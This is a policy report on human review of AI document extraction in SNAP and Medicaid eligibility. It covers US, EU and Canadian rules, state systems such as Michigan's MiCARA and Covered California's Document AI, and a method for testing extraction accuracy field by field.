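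That authority is section 17(b) of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Research, demonstration, and evaluations* section. It lets USDA waive most of the Act's requirements for a trial project with a time limit and an evaluation. The 2024 edition of the Code lists provisions that USDA may not waive. The list includes the duty to give applicants "timely, accurate, and fair service" and the time limit for deciding applications, but not the merit rule. A project could therefore change who reads the pay stub, but the state would still have to read it accurately. If USDA does not respond to a waiver request within 60 days, the waiver counts as approved unless the Act specifically prohibits it.

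SNAP participants asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) to overturn USDA's approval of state projects that stop people buying certain foods and drinks with their benefits. The court ruled for them on June 22, according to Mondaq's *District Court Vacates USDA Approval Of Five State SNAP Pilot Projects* (2026). It held that section 17(b) covers projects to improve SNAP's administrative efficiency, not projects to improve participants' health. It also held that USDA should have published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, because the projects were likely to have a significant impact on the public. A trial of contractors who certify applicants fits fairly easily within the court's reading of section 17(b). But a statewide trial might need a published notice, which would give applicants and unions a chance to object before it began.

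In such a project, a contractor's employee could compare the stub with the extracted fields and then approve or deny the case. The memo does not mention AI, and it invites states to test different personnel, not to remove human review. The change could still weaken that review if one company supplied both the software and the reviewers, because every override would be evidence of a mistake by the company's own product. A state could reduce this conflict of interest by hiring the reviewers from another company and having its own employees recheck a sample of their work.

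In *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity*, the Food Research & Action Center (FRAC), an anti-hunger advocacy group, argues for keeping the present rule. It says that SNAP's rules are complex and that merit employees bring extensive training and nonpartisan public service to the work. USDA's account of past failures supports the concern about expertise. But mistakes by workers in Tennessee's Medicaid program showed that merit status alone does not make someone a careful reviewer.

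States have a practical reason to want contractors, because many are short of staff and their share of SNAP's administrative costs rose on October 1, 2026. The USDA Food and Nutrition Administration's *SNAP Certification Policy Waiver Database* includes a list of active certification and administration waivers dated July 1, 2026. Readers can check there who may certify applicants in a particular state.

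### What remains of USDA's 2024 framework

The most detailed federal advice on human review of AI in SNAP is USDA's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also covers 15 other nutrition programs. USDA wrote it as required by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and took many of its definitions from M-24-10, a White House memo on federal use of AI. The framework's status is also the least certain of any federal advice on the subject, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the White House replaced the memo that April.

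Revoking the order removed the instruction under which the framework was issued, but did not automatically withdraw the framework. The framework was already mostly advisory. It described its contents as recommendations and left required practices for each program to later regulations or guidance. The February 2025 automation memo does not cite it. A state can still use the framework to design a review process, but should not treat it as a source of legal duties.

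The framework treated document reading inconsistently. One passage described converting scanned documents for further analysis as lower-risk "after validation by a human with program expertise". Another listed OCR that transcribes uploaded documents among the lowest-risk uses, without mentioning validation. The purpose of the reading may explain the difference, since making a letter searchable is fairly harmless but an extracted pay figure can determine the benefit. The framework put AI in its highest risk group if the output served as a principal basis for a decision about someone's benefits.

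USDA was clearer about what makes human review useful. Reviewers should know which errors to look for, have a manageable workload and have the authority to override the result. Staff who use AI to help calculate benefits should be able to do the calculation without it. Agencies should also monitor the process under real working conditions. If staff accept results without proper scrutiny, the agency should stop using the AI until it has redesigned the process and retrained staff. By this standard, having an employee click "confirm" on hundreds of fields an hour would not be adequate oversight.

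For adverse decisions, the framework called for a trained person to validate each recommendation and be accountable for it, rather than just watch a batch of cases run. The same advice covered decisions in an applicant's favour that could do harm if wrong, such as granting benefits that the person would later have to repay. In SNAP, misreading an income of $614.00 as $61.40 can cause this kind of overpayment.

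### Medicaid and data matches

Federal regulations allow a state Medicaid agency to delegate eligibility determinations only to another government agency with merit-based personnel standards, although some states can also rely on the federal insurance marketplace. Contractors can support the work but cannot make the decision. The rule does not require a caseworker to handle every case by hand, and states must renew coverage automatically when their data is sufficient. The important questions for Medicaid are therefore which cases need human review and what the reviewer must examine.

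The federal Privacy Act, as amended in 1988, gives people more specific protection when an agency uses a computer match to establish or check eligibility for a federal benefit program. Before it denies, reduces or ends benefits because of the match, the agency must normally verify the information independently. It must also notify the person and give them time to contest the findings.

Independent verification means investigating and confirming the specific facts behind the decision. Where relevant, these include the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had access to it, and when they had it. Checking the period would have exposed the averaging mistake in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

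A federal agency's data integrity board, which oversees its matching programs, can waive the verification step for information limited to the person's identity and the amount of benefits that the source agency paid. The board must have a high degree of confidence that the information is accurate.

The rule covers both SNAP and Medicaid, but only for matches that involve a federal system of records, such as one kept by the Social Security Administration. It does not apply when a state compares its own wage reports with its own case files. Separate Medicaid regulations partly fill that gap by barring a state from denying, reducing or ending coverage based on data obtained electronically unless it has first sought more information from the person.

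These rules do not cover software that misreads a document. Suppose a Social Security award letter shows $1,230 a month and the software records $1,320. The Privacy Act's matching rule would normally require the agency to verify the figure before cutting the person's benefits if it had come from a match with federal records, but the rule does not apply to a figure taken from a photograph of a letter. The person still has the ordinary rights to notice and a hearing, but has to spot the error first. An agency could close this gap by requiring a caseworker to compare any extracted amount with the document before using it to deny, reduce or end benefits.

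### Federal AI policy and state law

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025 to replace M-24-10. The memo sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight and give affected people a way to seek review or appeal.

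The memo would apply to a federal body such as the Social Security Administration if it used AI to decide benefits. It does not directly bind states, because it covers federal agencies' own use of AI, and federal funding does not make a state's SNAP or Medicaid office a federal agency. USDA or CMS could impose similar conditions on states, but would need to use its own authority over the program, as USDA does when it requires approval for AI.

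State laws can go further. Montana's House Bill 178, enacted in 2025, limits how state and local government may use AI and requires a person in a responsible position to review certain decisions or recommendations that AI produces. The law is not specific to benefits, and whether it covers extracted data is open to dispute. A pay figure is neither a decision nor a recommendation, even though a decision may follow directly from it. States have been changing their AI laws quickly, so an agency should ask its lawyers about current state law before it settles on a review process.

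### Europe and Canada

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The authorities that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties now apply from December 2027.

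A pay-stub reader might be exempt from these requirements. The Act makes an exception for AI that performs a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk of harm, including through material influence on a decision. Its introductory text gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task, which fairly describes turning a photographed stub into fields. A vendor could rely on that example, but an applicant could respond that the extracted income determines the benefit, so the software materially influences the decision. The applicant's argument is stronger if the figure goes straight into the rules engine than if a caseworker first checks it against the document.

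Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess each automated system and assign it one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The directive does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance. Because its rule concerns the final decision, an official could satisfy it while relying on a figure that nobody had compared with the original document.

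### The CHAI guides for Medicaid

The clearest rule about human decisions in Medicaid comes from voluntary guidance by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit membership group. On May 11, 2026, it published two guides to using AI in Medicaid, one on enrolling new people and the other on deciding existing members' cases. According to CHAI (2026), experts from more than 40 health organizations informed the guides. Four organizations led the work: the National Association of Community Health Centers, the insurer Centene, the nonprofit HealthTech 4 Medicaid, and Pair Team, a company that provides AI-enabled care management.

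The guides are not federal guidance, and their recommendations become binding only if a state puts them into a policy or contract. CHAI encourages states to do this and advises, for example, writing a ban on fully automated denials into procurement terms. CHAI released the guides three weeks before the June 1 deadline for federal rules on Medicaid's new work requirement, so a state that adopts the guides needs to check them against those rules.

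CHAI's recommendations have less consensus behind them than the number of organizations suggests. The list of participants in its *Use Case Best Practice Guide* on existing members includes any organization with at least one person who "showed interest and/or participated". It names health centers, insurers and technology companies, including the automation vendor UiPath, but no state Medicaid agency. Members voted on each recommendation, and one was automatically dropped only if two-thirds voted to exclude it. In principle, a recommendation could survive a majority vote against it, although members discussed and revised the disputed ones.

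The guide's central rule is that AI may recommend an outcome or flag a case, but a trained caseworker must make the final determination before any adverse action. The caseworker needs access to the underlying information and the authority to override the software, and must document the decision. CHAI specifies that this review means "more than glancing at an output". For instance, if wage data is missing or 60 days old, the system should block automatic disenrollment until a person has reviewed the file.

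The guide is less strict in places. One passage calls human review critical for "potential low-confidence denials and edge cases", which could suggest that high-confidence denials need less attention. Because software can assign high confidence to a wrong result, a state should adopt the broader wording and require a caseworker's decision before every adverse action.

Even then, the rule covers only mistakes that lead to an adverse action. If a SNAP agency adopted it, a caseworker would review the applicant whose year-to-date pay of $6,140.00 was read as two weeks' pay, because that error leads to a denial. The rule would not require anyone to open the pay stub of the household whose $614.00 was read as $814.00, because the agency would approve that application, even though it would pay the household too little.

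## Where current systems place the caseworker

Blake reports that officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all describe their AI tools as help for caseworkers, who still make the decisions. This doesn't establish who, if anyone, has compared an extracted figure with the pay stub. A caseworker who approves a case at the end may never open the image, while an applicant who sees the extracted pay on a screen at the start may spot a mistake in seconds. The systems now in use or on trial differ mainly in when a person first looks at an extracted value.

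| System | What the software does | When a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nava's Document AI, Pennsylvania and Maryland | Checks that an upload is legible and the right type, and extracts fields | The applicant, before submission |
| Nava's assistant, Riverside County | Fills in the application form | A helper, before submission |
| Covered California | Extracts fields and compares them with the application | The person uploading, then staff if the system flags a problem |
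| Kentucky's document scanning | Scans documents and uploads them | A merit worker, who assigns them to a case |
| Georgia's recertification bot | Fills in the case and flags mismatches | A merit worker, before recertification |
| Michigan's pay stub reading | Enters values from the stub | A worker, after the software has entered them |
| Michigan's case reader | Looks for errors in the whole case | An eligibility specialist, before approval |
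| Illinois and New Mexico no-change reports | Processes the report | A merit worker, only if the report is incomplete or shows a change |
| Texas death-match bot | Updates the case to send a notice of adverse action | Nobody, before the notice |

The details for Kentucky, Georgia, Illinois, New Mexico and Texas come from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's automation memo. USDA acknowledged each tool as a major change to the state's program, but this does not mean it tested the tools, and the memo contains no accuracy figures.

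### Before submission

Nava, a company that builds software for government, designed its Document AI to catch problems such as a blurred photo while the applicant still has the pay stub in hand and can most easily fix them. According to Civic Tech Chat's *Six Weeks to Launch*, a podcast episode that Nava sponsored, the company built the tool in six weeks to help Pennsylvania catch bad uploads before they reached a SNAP caseworker. The software checks whether an image is legible and shows the right type of document, then extracts key fields for review. Nava has since adapted it for a pilot that Maryland plans to extend statewide by December 2026.

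Applicants can opt out of the tool, or submit a document even if the software flags it. The second option matters for someone who does odd jobs and has only a handwritten invoice, because the software may not recognise a document that a caseworker would accept. Nava also kept program rules out of the software. The software can establish that an image is a clear pay stub, but a caseworker still has to decide whether the stub covers the right weeks and proves the household's current income.

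Document AI returns the extracted values only if the agency requests them. An agency could use it just to screen image quality and leave caseworkers to read the pay themselves. If the agency does request the values and puts them into the case, someone has to check that the software read them correctly, because an applicant's confirmation that a photo is sharp doesn't establish that. The episode's summary includes no accuracy rate or effect on payment errors.

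Nava is also testing an assistant in Riverside County, California, for staff who help residents apply for benefits. *政府審核福利已交AI把關 應留意盲區*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, reports that Nava announced the project on October 28, 2026 with the county's Children and Families Commission and the nonprofit Amplifi. The assistant fills in the application form, and staff can take over and correct the entries at any time. The assistant cannot submit the form; a person reviews and sends it.

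A helper sitting with the applicant can ask about an odd-looking figure, whereas a caseworker who opens the file two weeks later has to phone. But the helper does not decide eligibility and may not know which details affect the benefit. The agency still has to compare the form with the documents, especially if the assistant, rather than the applicant, supplied the numbers.

### Staff who see only the exceptions

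Covered California is the state's health insurance marketplace, and its enrollment system uses Google's Document AI, a different product from Nava's despite the name. The first reading check falls to whoever uploads the document, usually the applicant or someone helping with enrollment. Covered California's *Intelligent Document Processing (IDP) System Guide for Enrollers* (2024) sets out the steps:

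1. The user uploads a file, and a pop-up window shows a preview next to the values that the software has found.
2. The window asks whether all the details are correct. The user can answer yes, answer no but submit the document anyway, or upload another file.
3. If the software cannot extract anything, the user sees an error message and can replace the file or keep it.
4. If the software cannot verify some of the required details, the system sets a deadline for the applicant to provide a document that contains them all.
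5. If processing fails, the household's summary page shows the item as "Under Review".

Applicants are well placed to do this check because they know what they earn, but they also have reasons to do it badly. Someone who wants coverage today may click "yes" without reading, and someone who benefits from a lower income figure has little incentive to report that the software dropped a digit. The guide lists no option for correcting a single field, so an applicant who notices one wrong number has to replace the whole file or submit it with a general "no".

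The 2024 process covered only proof of citizenship, lawful presence, incarceration status and income, but the system has grown since. World Journal describes a Covered California guide from August 2026 and a filing that the marketplace sent to the federal government in March. According to the filing, the system supports more than 25 types of document, including pay stubs, tax returns and benefit award letters, and flags doubtful ones for staff. According to the guide, human review remains, and the system alerts the user if a document conflicts with the application.

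This arrangement can catch many misreadings without a caseworker opening every file. Suppose an applicant types $614 as two weeks' pay and uploads a stub that the software reads as $814. The two figures conflict, so the system can flag the document for a caseworker. This check depends on the applicant entering the figure independently. If software had filled in the application from the same stub, both figures would be $814 and the system would not detect the error. An agency that adds automatic form-filling to such a system may therefore disable its main check on extraction errors, even if the document reader stays the same.

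Even a correct match can be weak evidence of an applicant's income. According to Covered California's *Attestation of Income Task Guide for Enrollers* (2025), attestation forms, in which applicants state their own income, go through the same document processing. Even if the software reads the form correctly, the agency has only the applicant's own statement of the amount.

The published results concern speed and workload. Route Fifty's *California’s health insurance marketplace further expands AI for document verification* (2026) reports that the tool verifies documents in seconds, while final verification used to take between 72 hours and three weeks. The faster process helps people who would otherwise get a call saying that the coverage they thought they had was not yet final. Google Cloud's *Covered California Partners with Google Public Sector to Use AI to Accelerate* (2026) claims a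 40% reduction in manual tasks. Neither figure measures accuracy, and manual work would fall just as much if the software accepted documents that staff should have questioned.

Covered California publishes some accuracy claims, but they cover its AI-driven identity check and don't measure how often Document AI misreads a pay stub. In *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations To Uncover Suspicious Healthcare* (2026), a March 30 letter to CMS, the marketplace says the check detects nearly 100% of fraudulent attempts and has a success rate of 95–98% for identity verification. The first number can include only fraud that somebody eventually discovered. If the second means that 95 to 98 of every 100 people get through, the other two to five need another way to prove who they are, and some of them will be honest applicants.

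### Before a SNAP determination

Kentucky has a merit worker assign each scanned document to a case early in the process. The worker can notice that a pay stub belongs to a different household before anyone uses it, which guards against the kind of misfiling that Indiana's notices made hard to detect.

Georgia's bot automates more of the process. It handles recertifications, in which households that already get SNAP apply to continue, but only when the applicant has electronically provided documents for everything reported. The bot fills in the information, compares the application with existing data in the eligibility system, and flags mismatches. A merit worker then reviews the case and recertifies the household.

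USDA describes a bot that compares the application with the old record, not with the documents. Suppose the earner's pay has risen from $614 to $714 and she forgets to change it on the form. The application and the record both list $614, so the bot finds no mismatch. The only evidence of the raise is the new pay stub she uploaded, which the worker has to open to see it. Georgia's design gives the worker that chance, but an office that lets workers treat "no flags" as a finished review would overpay the household.

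States also differ in when a caseworker handles a change of address. When a Georgia household tells the state's virtual agent that it has moved, the agent flags the case, and a merit worker makes any update that requires judgment. New Mexico's UpdateBot takes the new address from a chatbot, enters it in the eligibility system and then creates a task for a caseworker. If the caseworker gets to the task late, a notice could already have gone to the wrong address. In Tennessee, a family lost Medicaid coverage because of a wrong address, so agencies should check addresses early as well as income.

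### When no worker looks unless something has changed

Many households must file a periodic report partway through their approval period to say whether their circumstances have changed. In Illinois and New Mexico, a bot processes the report if the household reports no change. Kentucky does the same by phone, with a virtual agent that records the answers and the caller's spoken signature. In all three states, an incomplete report or a reported change creates a task for a merit worker.

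Automating a no-change report preserves any earlier mistake, though it looks like the safest thing to automate because it leaves the benefit as it was. If software misread the $614.00 stub as $814.00 at the first application, the household can truthfully report that nothing has changed, since the earner has the same job at the same pay. The bot then keeps the $814.00, and the household loses about another $619 over the next six months. The household would have a chance to object if the form printed the income on file and asked whether it is right, but not if it asked only "has anything changed?"

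Michigan automates similar reports but has a person check the result. The state's *Revolutionizing Smart Benefit Systems* (2024), an application for an award from an association of state technology officials, says that 49% of applications and benefit reviews arrive by mail as handwritten forms. Google's Document AI extracts the answers, and rules then check them for changes. Only forms with no changes go on to the automated process, which also checks outside data for changes the household did not report. An eligibility specialist confirms the result before certifying benefits.

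This last step would matter most if the software missed a tick in a "yes" box. The software would then treat a changed form as unchanged, and no later rule would catch the mistake because the rules use the extracted answers. A specialist who looks at the scanned page could catch it.

Michigan says that each review used to take around 20 minutes, and that full automation saves more than 10 minutes and partial automation about five. It estimates a total saving of 3,390 hours, which would equal about 20,300 reviews if each saved 10 minutes. The state produced these estimates to win an award, and they don't show whether specialists use the remaining minutes to compare the form with the extracted answers or simply accept the result.

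Unlike the other systems, the Texas death-match bot goes straight to an adverse action without caseworker review. Limiting it to one-person households is sensible, since no surviving family member loses food assistance because of the match. But a perfect match shows only that two records name the same person. If someone at the source recorded the death of the wrong person, the match can still be perfect, and no one reviews the decision before the recipient opens the notice.

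### Michigan's pay stub reader and case reader

Michigan has two other tools at different points in a SNAP case. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, described both to a state Senate subcommittee on March 17, 2026. One uses optical character recognition to scan documents such as pay stubs and enter the information. Knezek said the aim was to avoid human error during entry while allowing people to verify the information afterward, according to the Michigan Advance, a news site.

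"Allowing for" verification is weaker than requiring it, and Michigan has not explained whether a worker must compare every pay figure with the stub, only the low-scoring ones, or none unless something looks wrong. A worker who types in the pay has to look at the stub, but if software has already filled in the field, the worker can move on without opening the image.

The other tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), reviews the whole case. It runs on Google Vertex AI, a platform for building AI applications, and combines AI with rule-based indicators to find possible errors or inconsistencies before the state approves a SNAP case. An eligibility specialist then decides what to do about them. The department told the Michigan Advance that staff remain responsible for all case decisions.

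Whether the case reader makes up for the pay stub reader's mistakes depends on what MiCARA examines. If it checks the image of the stub, it might detect that $814.00 should be $614.00. If it works from the extracted data, the wrong figure will appear consistently throughout the case, and the monthly income calculated from it will be arithmetically correct. A wage record from the employer could still reveal a conflict, but only if the state has a recent one. Michigan has not published enough detail to show whether MiCARA checks the image or works from the extracted data.

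The department also said that it does not use public-facing generative AI to process cases. That rules out pasting an applicant's file into a consumer chatbot, but not using a generative model, which Vertex AI can provide, inside the state's own secure system. This matters to the specialist because a generative model can explain a flag in fluent prose that does not correspond to anything in the file. The department said it tells applicants that their information may go through data matching and review processes, a description that would not lead many of them to expect AI.

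### What the Michigan figures leave out

Knezek told senators that MiCARA had done 17,500 case reads in three months. In about 1,500 reads, he said, it had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, or roughly $100 per read, according to Michigan Public. Blake gives the same two totals but doesn't mention the 1,500, so the tool appears to have found the $150,000 across all 17,500 reads, or less than $9 per read. Anyone using these numbers to judge the tool needs to know which account is right and how the department chose the 1,500 reads.

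A larger problem is that the "potential" amount may include false flags. If the department added up the flagged amounts before workers had checked them, false flags would make the tool look more successful. For example, if the $150,000 came from 300 unchecked flags of $500 each, the total would be the same whether most of the flags were right or most were wrong.

| | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
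|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Potential errors reported | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Flags that a worker confirms | 270 | 60 |
| Real errors found | $135,000 | $30,000 |
| Households questioned for nothing | 30 | 240 |

In the right-hand column, 240 households with correct cases may have to send more proof or wait longer for food assistance, and some may lose benefits by missing a deadline. Knezek's totals also leave out the errors MiCARA missed. The department could estimate those by having experienced staff fully review a random sample of the cases the tool passed.

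The totals don't separate overpayments from underpayments either. A household would welcome a flag that warned of an upcoming underpayment. But Knezek said the tool can target the cases most likely to contain a payment error and also "the ones that are most likely for fraud". A worker who expects fraud may read an innocent discrepancy less charitably than one who expects a typing mistake. In the state's MiDAS unemployment system, the software itself treated discrepancies as fraud.

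Targeting also raises a question of fairness. Knezek said that households of one or two people account for the most errors, while larger households account for the largest errors in dollars. Michigan will question more families with children if it ranks cases by the money at stake, and more people who live alone if it ranks them by the likelihood of an error.

Coverage is smaller than "every single case" suggests. More than 1.4 million people in Michigan received SNAP in July 2025. Even if every case had three members, 17,500 reads would cover about 52,500 people, or under 4% of recipients. A fairer comparison would use only the cases due for certification in those three months, but Knezek's reported testimony doesn't give that number.

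### The ACLU's request for Michigan's records

On July 30, 2026 the ACLU of Michigan asked the department for the missing information under the state's freedom of information law. The letter, ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), contains 13 requests. Several of them would help establish whether human review of the tool's flags works:

- test results that the department required before it bought the tool
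- the procedures and training for staff who review flags, and whether they can see the tool's reasoning or only its output
- records of false, fabricated or unreliable outputs
- error rates for applicants with limited English or with incomplete or unusual documents
- the number of applications that the tool has reviewed, and how many ended in approval, denial or a new calculation
- anything the department sent to USDA for approval, or its reasons for not seeking approval

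The last request has a strong basis because USDA's approval rule covers tools that flag case records for additional review, and MiCARA does almost exactly that. Michigan may well have obtained that approval, but the public statements reported by the Michigan Advance and Michigan Public do not mention it.

The ACLU also argues that because the payment error rate does not count wrongful denials, it gives a state an incentive to accept a tool that flags too many cases. That concern is reasonable, but it is not evidence that MiCARA has caused any denials, and the letter identifies no applicant who lost benefits because of it. The records on approvals and denials could help show whether the concern is justified, particularly if the department compared flagged cases with similar ones the tool had not reviewed.

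The ACLU asked for a response within five business days. Michigan Public's report the following week mentions no reply. The department may have replied privately since then, but when Blake wrote about MiCARA in November, state officials had still not disclosed how often it incorrectly flags a case.

### What other states are buying

Much of what is publicly known about these purchases comes from *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help* (November 2026), an investigation for Proof News by CalMatters reporter Rebecca Plevin, which Blake summarises. Nevada spent about $1 million on SAS Payment Integrity for Food Assistance, which analyses the state's SNAP caseload and scores possible errors by risk so that workers can start with the cases most likely to contain a mistake. West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early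 2027. Florida's $4 million machine-learning project has the same aim.

With these tools, caseworkers review a case after it has been flagged. The tools do not do the initial reading of a pay stub, and a low risk score does not mean that anyone has checked the income against the document. If a state assigns its most experienced staff to high-scoring cases, the other cases may get less scrutiny than before.

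SAS reported that its system helped Nevada workers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months. If all of those overpayments were real and would have continued, they would add up to more than the system's purchase price in about eight months. Most of that money is the federal government's, which pays the full cost of benefits until October 2027. Nevada would gain mainly from a lower error rate, but that rate also counts underpayments, which SAS's figure leaves out.

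Nevada has said that the system has not caused wrongful denials or delayed benefits. To know that, the state would have to recheck the flagged cases in which it later cut or refused benefits, and compare how long flagged and unflagged households waited. Blake reports the state's claim but no such study.

Michigan and Nevada have used their systems on real cases, but no outsider has published a measurement of the systems' mistakes. Marketplace, which interviewed Plevin, calls the systems "untested", which is fair if it refers to this lack of published measurement but too strong if it means that nobody has tried them. Seven members of Congress, including Maxwell Alejandro Frost of Florida, made a similar point in August when they called the technology "relatively unproven". Advocates had also warned that there was little evidence of safeguards, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to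 help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

West Virginia is best placed to produce better evidence because its system is not yet fully running. The state could have staff review a random sample of cases now and record overpayments, underpayments and processing times. Once the system is live, the state could score every case but withhold the flags from workers in a randomly chosen group. If the cases with visible flags had fewer confirmed errors, without more wrongful denials or longer waits, the state would have evidence that the flags help, which a vendor's total or an official's assurance cannot provide.

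## Testing the extraction and choosing which fields a person checks

An agency can find out how often software misreads its documents before any applicant depends on the result. Staff take documents that have already arrived, read the values themselves, and compare them with the extracted fields. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a test set from the agency's own documents and record the correct value of every field.
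2. Measure accuracy separately for each field and each type of document.
3. Compare the confidence scores with actual accuracy.
4. Choose which fields a person will check.
5. Repeat the test after every change to the model behind the software.

Most published tests of this kind come from banks, hospitals and software researchers. They show what can go wrong, but an agency can't assume it will get the same accuracy, because its documents are different.

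### Building the test set

The test set should start with a random sample of recent uploads, including the crumpled, dark and tilted ones. A random sample will contain few handwritten stubs or letters in other languages, so the agency should add more of those and report their results separately. Invented documents are a poor substitute for real ones. Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, made up some maternity forms for a first round of tests and note that the handwriting was often much neater than on real forms.

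Two people should read each document without seeing the software's answer, and a third should settle any disagreement, because even trained readers differ. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three people label the same pages of handwritten clinical forms. Their agreement was perfect on some items, with a score of 1, but only 0.81 on others. The team also used 25 pages to develop its cognitive-test system and kept 475 for testing. An agency needs to keep its test documents separate too, because a vendor that has tuned its product on them will get a misleadingly high score.

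The agency also has to define a correct answer. "$614" and "$614.00" should match, but dates are harder. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles the many date formats on invoices and order forms by comparing the numbers in each date, so March 15 and April 15 of the same year count as a match. A benefits agency would need a stricter rule, because the month determines whether a pay stub is recent enough to use.

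### The federal prototype

Public Benefits Studio's *Document extraction to accelerate application processing* describes a prototype that a General Services Administration (GSA) team built from October 2024 to May 2025 to read documents for benefits applications. The team tested it on W-2s (annual wage statements), 1099s (statements of other income) and DD214s (military discharge papers). The test files were PDFs, screenshots and phone photos, including some of crumpled paper. The prototype shows the extracted values in editable fields next to the image so that a person can check them quickly.

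The software correctly identified 100% of the 1099s and 99% of the W-2s, but these figures only measure whether it recognised the type of form. Software can recognise a W-2 and still misread $31,400 as $81,400, or take the amount from the wrong box, because the form lists several wage amounts. Recognising the form is also easier than extracting the amounts, because the prototype looked for keywords and their positions, and a form's title can stay legible in a photo that blurs the smaller figures.

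Only one of the Public Benefits Studio's results might cover the amounts, an average accuracy improvement of 14% over three rounds of testing. The Studio doesn't give the starting accuracy, so this could mean a rise from 50% to 57% or from 86% to 98%. It also doesn't give the number of documents. It did not test pay stubs, and it left handwritten forms for later.

The team compares automation with a 31% error rate for manual work, a figure it attributes to ABBYY, which sells document-reading software. An agency should instead have its own staff type in the values from the test documents, then count their mistakes alongside the software's. Otherwise it can't tell whether the software is an improvement.

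### Accuracy by field and type of document

The published test closest to pay stub extraction comes from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. In *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five combinations of software on payslips and financial statements from the bank's customer checks. The best combination read 96.92% of payslip fields correctly, or 189 of 195. The other four read between 80% and 94% correctly.

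A SNAP agency could not treat 3% as its own error rate. The bank's five payslip fields were net pay, commission, month, year and currency, whereas SNAP starts from gross pay, which software can confuse with net pay or a year-to-date total. The 3% figure also comes from only 39 payslips. The bank's analysts still review every extracted field, because regulation requires it.

Accuracy can differ as much between two fields on a page as between two products. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests on 750 images of bank checks. The tests used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when software misses values or returns wrong ones. Nearly every generative model scored at least 0.988 on the bank's name, which had only a few possible answers. The commercial systems scored between 0.468 and 0.795 on the date. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 99% of the dates but returned 686 wrong ones along with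 304 right ones. A pay stub may show a pay date, two period dates and a printing date, so an agency should score each date field separately.

Agencies should also test extraction separately from any calculation or judgment that the same product performs. *LAVA*, by Shu, Wang and colleagues, reports tests on about 1,000 mortgage documents at BMO, a Canadian bank. The best system gave a wrong answer about 1% of the time when it only had to extract content, but 28% of the time when it had to apply several steps of logic. The simpler systems used for comparison failed on 82% to 90% of the exceptional cases that needed such logic. A similar case in SNAP is working out regular monthly income from a pay stub with tips, back pay and a missed shift.

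Handwriting remains difficult for AI models to read. Pather and colleagues screened 17 models and tested the most promising on 49 real maternity forms from South Africa. The best reached about 85% accuracy on fields with a fixed list of answers. In free text, the lowest error rate was still one error for every two words. When a model could not interpret a field, it left it blank, filled in something plausible or made up a value, without flagging the uncertainty. Newer models may do better, but the agency has to test the version it will use.

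### What an overall figure hides

Suppose an agency tests 1,000 pay stubs. The software reads gross pay correctly on 99% of the 900 printed stubs and 85% of the 100 handwritten ones. Overall accuracy is 97.6%, but the software is 15 times as likely to misread gross pay on a handwritten stub as on a printed one. People with handwritten stubs may mostly work for small employers that don't use payroll software.

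Accuracy can differ between languages partly because the document types differ. At OCBC, the best combination read 92.81% of the fields correctly on non-English documents (Chinese and Indonesian). The totals that Han and colleagues report imply about 83.6% on English ones. Payslips were easier to read, and they made up 29 of the 52 non-English documents but only 10 of the 68 English ones. That difference alone would produce about half of the nine-point gap. To learn whether language matters, an agency should compare accuracy on payslips in each language.

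The best product overall may also be the wrong one for a particular group of applicants. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) reports that the model with the highest total score for reading handwriting was not the most accurate on Chinese text. An agency with many Chinese-speaking applicants could therefore choose a less accurate product for them if it compared only total scores.

Language models may misread unusual names because they tend to produce likely text. *WildHandBench* (2026) compares people and models on difficult handwriting. People scored 77.1% and the best model 71.9%. For every model, at least 63% of the errors came from expecting certain text rather than from misjudging the shapes on the page, compared with 49% for people. The benchmark did not single out names, but the same tendency could turn a rare surname into a common one that looks normal to the caseworker. A later data match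 might then find no wages or another person's wages.

An agency can test for this without guessing applicants' ethnicity. It can choose documents with hyphenated names, two surnames, accents or uncommon spellings, and measure the name field's accuracy on those alone. The Public Benefits Studio included unusual names and non-English characters when it trained its prototype, but published no separate results for them.

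### How many documents are enough

Accuracy per field understates how many cases contain a mistake, so *Joint Extraction Matters* (2025) also reports accuracy per document, which counts a document as correct only if every requested field is right. Suppose an applicant's packet has 20 extracted fields, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so about 18% of such packets contain at least one error.

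| Accuracy of each field | Packets of 20 fields with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 95% | 64% |
| 97% | 46% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Real errors tend to cluster because one blurred photo can cause errors in several fields. The same number of errors then falls in fewer packets, with more errors in each.

Software that makes no errors in a test can still make errors in use. If it misreads 1% of gross pay fields, it has about a 5% chance of reading 300 in a row correctly. So if the agency tests 300 fields and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no more than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at that confidence level is 3 divided by the number of error-free fields, so showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 fields with no errors.

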